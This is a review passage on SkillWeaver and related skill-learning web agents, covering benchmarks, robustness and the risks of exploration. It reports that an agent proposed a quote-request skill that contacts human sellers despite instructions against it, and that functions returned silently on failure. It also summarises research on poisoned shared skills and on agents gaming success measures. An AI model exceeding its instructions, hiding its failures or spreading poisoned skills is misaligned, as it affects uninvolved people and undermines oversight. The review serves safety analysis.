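Models have improved so much since SkillWeaver that its original scores are a poor guide to how well today's agents perform. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 59.7% on the WebArena subset without skills, twice what GPT-4o scored with skills on the larger set. With WebXSkill, GPT-5 completed 67–72% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, depending on which automatic judge scored them, compared with 53–61% without skills. These are the highest scores among the skill learners discussed here, but models of late 2026 can probably score higher.

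Wang and colleagues also tested SkillWeaver with GPT-5 and reported 37.4%, 22 points below the agent without skills. This gap can't be attributed to the skills alone, because the agent software was different and the two scores seem to come from different sets of tasks. SkillWeaver's 30.2% on the forum matches 32 of the 106 forum tasks in the full benchmark, but doesn't match any whole number of the 19 forum tasks in the subset.

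A fairer test put SkillWeaver's functions into WebXSkill's software. GPT-5 scored 59.7%, the same as without skills. It completed five more tasks across the shop, GitLab and the map, but five fewer across the CMS and the forum. With a large Qwen model, the functions lowered the score from 45.5% to 43.5%.

The functions mostly ran, with an execution success rate of 84.1%. But in SkillWeaver's own software, GPT-5 called a function in only 37.7% of tasks, and it used about 7 of the roughly 88 functions available per site. More than 60% of the functions in the library retrieve information, and many of those only read what is on the page, which GPT-5 can probably do unaided. Zheng and colleagues expected stronger agents to learn more complex skills. Testing that would require a stronger model to do the exploring, but this test apparently used the functions already released with the paper.

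### When websites change

The original experiments used the same sites for exploration and testing. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) examined what happens when a site changes after the agent has learned skills on it. They built 355 tasks on GitLab, Magento and WordPress and let four methods learn on one version or theme of each site. They then tested the methods on that version or theme and on a different one where the same tasks were still possible. In some tests they also added pop-up windows that blocked the page.

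SkillWeaver's average success rate across three 2025 models fell from 35.1% on the original sites to 17.8% on the changed ones, and to 9.7% when pop-ups were added. The other methods' success rates fell less when the sites changed. Agent Skill Induction's, for example, fell from 53.7% to 41.8%, though adding pop-ups lowered it to 15.8%. Chen and colleagues did not include an agent without skills in this comparison, so some of the decline may be because the changed sites were harder for any agent.

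SkillWeaver's functions rarely reported errors even when its success rate fell sharply. On the changed sites with pop-ups, only 5.2% of its function calls counted as failures, compared with 36.0% for Agent Skill Induction. Yet the agent called functions more often than on the original sites and took 18.8 steps per task, up from 11.3. One likely reason for the low failure rate is that some functions, like `update_product_quantity`, return without an error when a button is missing.

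Moving skills to a different website is harder still. In tests by He and colleagues, agents learned skills on one live site and used them on another, and SkillWeaver averaged 16.6% across 30 such pairs. SCAFFOLD averaged 35.9%, partly because its skills describe a page element in words and a small vision model finds it on the current page. WebXSkill can instead give the agent a skill as written steps, which it follows with ordinary clicks. With skills in this form, learned only on WebArena's sites, GPT-5 completed 85.1% of tasks on 11 live websites from another benchmark, WebVoyager, compared with 71.9% without skills.

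## Can such an agent keep improving, and what risks come with it?

SkillWeaver improves itself in a narrow sense. Every function that enters the library stays available for the rest of the exploration, so the agent can later complete tasks that would have taken too many steps at the start. The model stays the same, and people fixed the rest of the learning procedure in advance. Zheng and colleagues end their paper by envisioning agents that improve by "evolving a collective skill base", but in their experiments one agent built each library and a second agent only used it.

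In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that a fixed learning procedure is not enough for lasting, general self-improvement. They borrow the idea of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, from psychology. For example, an athlete taking up a new sport may know that she has endurance but lacks agility, plan her training accordingly, and look for a coach when practice alone stops helping. In most self-improving agents, people do this kind of thinking when they design the system. Liu and van der Schaar expect such designs to fall short when the agent moves to tasks the designers did not anticipate, or when its abilities outgrow the procedure. An agent may, for instance, become much better at solving tasks than at judging its own solutions, which makes a learning loop that depends on those judgments less effective.

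Their case study of Voyager, a Minecraft agent, applies almost unchanged to SkillWeaver, which adapts Voyager's scheme. Voyager tracks what it can do and chooses its next task, and it did better this way than with a curriculum designed by an expert. But it acquires every skill by the same routine and never considers whether another routine would work better. SkillWeaver's agent also chooses its own tasks, but no stage checks whether the growing library makes the agent better at using the site, or whether it should use more iterations for testing and fewer for new skills. For example, the agent failed to verify its function for adding a GitLab collaborator because it had no real email address. An agent in charge of its own learning might have looked for a list of users first.

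Liu and van der Schaar argue that an agent directs its own learning if it makes the decisions while it learns, even if people told it to reflect on that learning. This is their answer to the objection that such an agent is still following a human design. By their standard, SkillWeaver's agent is only partly self-directed, because it chooses what to learn but uses a learning method that people designed. Their argument rests mostly on case studies, which are better evidence of what current agents lack than of how much agents would gain from having it.

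SkillWeaver's gains stay in the skill library for one website, so its agent is not an AI that builds better AI. Its skills, such as a function that filters used cars, do not help anyone train a successor to GPT-4o, and the agent cannot rewrite the program that runs it. Other researchers study agents that work on AI itself. In the tasks of *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent forms hypotheses about a machine-learning model, edits and runs code, and selects a final solution within a fixed budget. What an agent learns from such tasks could in principle help produce better models.

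### Yu Su's case for continual learning

Yu Su, the paper's last author, sees learning of this kind as the main thing capable agents still lack. In *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Su (2026) defined intelligence as the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems from the available context, and expertise as reliable and efficient action, with judgment, in a particular domain. A leading model may solve a hard problem at first sight, but it starts the next one largely from scratch. Su calls a system that gains intelligence without expertise the "world's smartest novice".

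He argues that a larger model cannot solve this by itself, because the details that matter are local and keep changing. Two companies may configure the same software differently. To schedule a meeting well, an assistant needs to know whose time takes priority and which meetings are urgent, as well as when everyone is free. An agent has to learn these details where it works.

Su defines continual learning as "adaptive compression of experience into reusable structures for future behavior". These structures include skills, model parameters, graphs and world models, which predict how an environment will respond. SkillWeaver fits much of this definition because it turns a record of several pages and actions into a short function. It fits the word "adaptive" less well, because Su means that what a system has already learned should change how it compresses later experience. In SkillWeaver, earlier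 functions affect which tasks the agent proposes and what its new functions can call, but the model's instructions for writing functions stay the same.

Su's most ambitious idea is that a model of fixed intelligence might gain expertise without limit. Given the same time and experience, a more intelligent agent would gain only a little more expertise with a weak learning algorithm, but much more with a strong one. Above a threshold that Su calls "escape intelligence", a model with a strong enough algorithm could keep gaining expertise without becoming more intelligent. Existing models might already be above this threshold, in which case better learning methods could be worth more than larger models.

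This is a conjecture, and it depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet demonstrated. SkillWeaver cannot demonstrate it, because a website has a limited number of useful operations, and its score soon leveled off when He and colleagues reran the method. Su believes that agents will need to learn both inside and outside the model's parameters, and he considers how to combine the two an open problem. Su also sees a conflict between learning, which requires a system to change, and reliability, which requires it to resist change.

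Su also has a commercial interest in the argument. He founded NeoCognition with Xiang Deng and SkillWeaver co-author Yu Gu to build agents meant to specialize through experience. According to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*, the company had about 15 employees and no public product when it announced the funding. It planned to sell mainly to established software companies. In his pitch, Su said that current agents complete tasks as intended only about half the time, but the company had published no benchmark to support that figure. His distinction between intelligence and expertise may be right, but it gives customers and investors who accept it a reason to pay for what NeoCognition is developing.

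### Can models write their own expertise?

Tests from 2026 support the first half of Su's case, that local know-how is valuable. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, with and without skills written by people. These skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts. They raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%.

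Skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered pass rates instead. In a separate test, three agents wrote skills in one session and used them in a fresh one, and their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any skills. *SoK* (2026), which drew on an earlier version of the benchmark with other agents, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

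The test also left out practice, the part of SkillWeaver that matters most. Li and colleagues told the first session not to solve the task, so it wrote instructions for something it had not done. In a small sample of runs they examined, the second session often never opened the skills, and in ten of twelve runs by two of the agents, it did not mention them. SkillWeaver writes its functions after practice and puts the selected ones in the agent's prompt. The result is therefore a warning about skills written without practice, but only weak evidence against SkillWeaver.

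In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models expert-written skills and had each model look for problems and improve the text thirty times in a row, without trying a task or receiving any judgment of the result. Each model then worked with its own revised versions. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty, from 40.2% to 25.7%. Every model did worse than with the original skills. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites removed the whole benefit of the skills, and on medical calculations the models ended up slightly less accurate than with no skill.

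To find out why, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's text. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. After thirty rewrites, the expert's skill still had 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models had mostly dropped what only the expert had supplied. Restoring the lost items that the models never wrote themselves recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items, so losing the expert-only items probably caused much of the decline.

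SkillWeaver tests its functions instead of rewriting them blindly, and it uses the site to learn details that no model could reliably guess, such as the exact name of GitLab's dialog for deleting branches. According to Guo and colleagues, much of a skill's value lies in such details. They would also be the first thing lost if someone later asked a model to tidy the library without testing the result.

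Feedback reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a test checks only the features it uses. If a repair damages an optional parameter and the next test leaves that parameter out, the function can still pass. Guo and colleagues note more generally that success on the tested tasks does not guarantee that a rewrite has kept what other tasks need. They also mention a small experiment in *SkillLearnBench*, a benchmark of skill-learning methods, in which models revised skills after seeing agents use them. Accuracy rose at first, then fell within four rounds.

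### Learning with feedback

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents under conditions closer to SkillWeaver's. Agents worked through 100 related tasks in each of five fields, including law, health care and office work. After every task, the agent received feedback and could create or change skills for later tasks. This improved results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, compared with starting afresh on each task.

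The skills may have contributed little to that gain. For two of the models and three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept the earlier tasks and feedback in their context but maintained no skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the published rewards average about 0.47 for agents that started afresh and about 0.57 for those that learned, whether or not they maintained skills. Skills helped more with repeatable procedures and strict output formats, while keeping only the earlier tasks and feedback was often better for open-ended tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* similarly reports that agents that simply kept their history in context outperformed agents with dedicated memory systems.

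This challenges SkillWeaver, which never tested its library against a plain record of the exploration. A library does have practical advantages, since functions save model calls and take up less of the prompt than such a record. Most of SkillWeaver's skills are also repeatable procedures, the kind for which Guan and colleagues found a benefit. But in their test, GPT-4o, which built SkillWeaver's libraries, accumulated more skills than a stronger model and reused them less often.

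*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), from Su's own group, found that memory can make an agent worse. It compared sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks deliberately reused solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with ordinary sequences, where nothing guaranteed any overlap. The sequences with deliberate reuse showed more clearly which memory designs helped agents learn. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes lowered performance. SkillWeaver's tests were closer to the sequences with deliberate reuse, since it explored the same sites on which it later worked and many WebArena tasks share a template.

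One way to limit the harm is to keep skills away from tasks they do not suit. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code over twelve rounds, and only skills that passed execution tests entered its memory. When the agent retrieved skills only from the same family of tasks, it scored on average 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an agent that never updated its memory. When it used one memory for all tasks, it scored about 0.008 lower than the agent that never updated its memory. SkillWeaver's libraries separate skills by website, but not by kind of task within a site.

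Together, these experiments favor skills that come from practice, pass tests and stay close to the tasks for which the agent learned them. SkillWeaver's skills meet the first criterion but only partly meet the second, because its tests have weaknesses. None of the experiments shows an agent improving without limit while its underlying model stays the same.

### Side effects of exploration

An agent that learns by practicing on a live website can affect other people, for example by sending a message to a business. Researchers can reset WebArena's simulated sites after a bad action, but they can't take back a message that the business has already read. The agent also explores without a request from a user, so there may be no one who wanted the action or is watching for its result.

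In their ethics statement, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that exploration on live sites could trigger harmful actions. They instructed the agent to avoid actions with possible side effects, such as creating accounts or interacting with human users. For the live evaluation, they also checked by hand that every action was safe before the agent carried it out. The statement does not describe a manual check during exploration.

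One skill in the paper's appendix seems to conflict with those instructions. `request_quote_for_multiple_listings` is meant to search for several vehicles on a car sales site and send a separate quote request for each. A quote request normally goes to a seller, who is a human user of the site and may spend time answering. Zheng and colleagues present the skill as an example of a complex task that is hard for current agents, and do not discuss its effect on sellers. It is unclear whether the agent ever sent a request, because the skill's usage log may be wrong. But the skill's existence suggests that an instruction in the prompt did not reliably keep the agent from proposing such tasks.

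Su's talk deals with reliability, not harmful actions. He addressed harmful actions three months after SkillWeaver, as last author of another paper led by Boyuan Zheng. In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) write that safety research has not kept pace with several fast-growing lines of work, including autonomous exploration. Trained annotators rated 4,939 actions on 193 real websites by their consequences. Following a link is safe, adding an item to a cart is low-risk, and posting a public review, sending an email or scheduling a test drive is high-risk. Scheduling a test drive, like requesting a quote, takes up a seller's time.

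The researchers then asked language models to rate the same kinds of action. GPT-4o recognized between 24% and 55% of the high-risk actions, depending on the type of website and on whether it saw a screenshot or text. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But SkillWeaver relied on GPT-4o to follow its safety instructions, and GPT-4o cannot avoid risky actions that it mistakes for harmless ones.

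Training a small Qwen model on the annotated actions raised the share of high-risk actions it recognized from 20% to 76%, so it still missed about one in four. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low where money or legal commitments are involved. The guardrail they propose rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it. If the risk exceeds a level set by the user, the agent pauses so the user can approve, reject or change the action.

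Skills make such a guardrail harder to apply, because it rates one action at a time on the current page, while a single call to a SkillWeaver function may click and type many times. Either the guardrail would have to intervene before each click inside the function, or somebody would have to rate the whole function in advance. During unattended exploration there is also no user to ask, so the safe choice would be to reject every action above the threshold. The agent would then need a copy of the site to learn tasks such as placing an order.

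### Shared skills and human inspection

Passing skills between agents creates a further risk, since whoever receives a library has to trust its source. *SkillHarm* (2026), which Su co-authored, finds that this trust makes third-party skills a target for attackers, and that a poisoned skill may do harm only in a later task. A successful first use therefore doesn't show that a borrowed skill is safe.

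SkillWeaver's main protection is that its skills are readable code. Before an agent uses a library, a person can search it for functions that submit forms or delete things, and remove any that should not be there. Reading the code can also reveal faults that the tests miss, such as the silent failure of `update_product_quantity`. The fixed learning procedure also helps because it leaves a natural point for this review, after exploration ends and before the first real task.

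To inspect a function, a reviewer must know Python and the website, and must read the code itself because its description may be wrong. Deleting a function breaks any others that call it, and does not undo what the agent did on the site while learning it. A larger library also takes more work to review. Liu and van der Schaar argue that oversight will have to develop alongside agents that direct their own learning, because such agents may acquire unsafe behavior or learn to exploit the way their success is measured. And if agents store part of their expertise in the model's parameters, as Su thinks they must, people will not be able to check that part by reading it.
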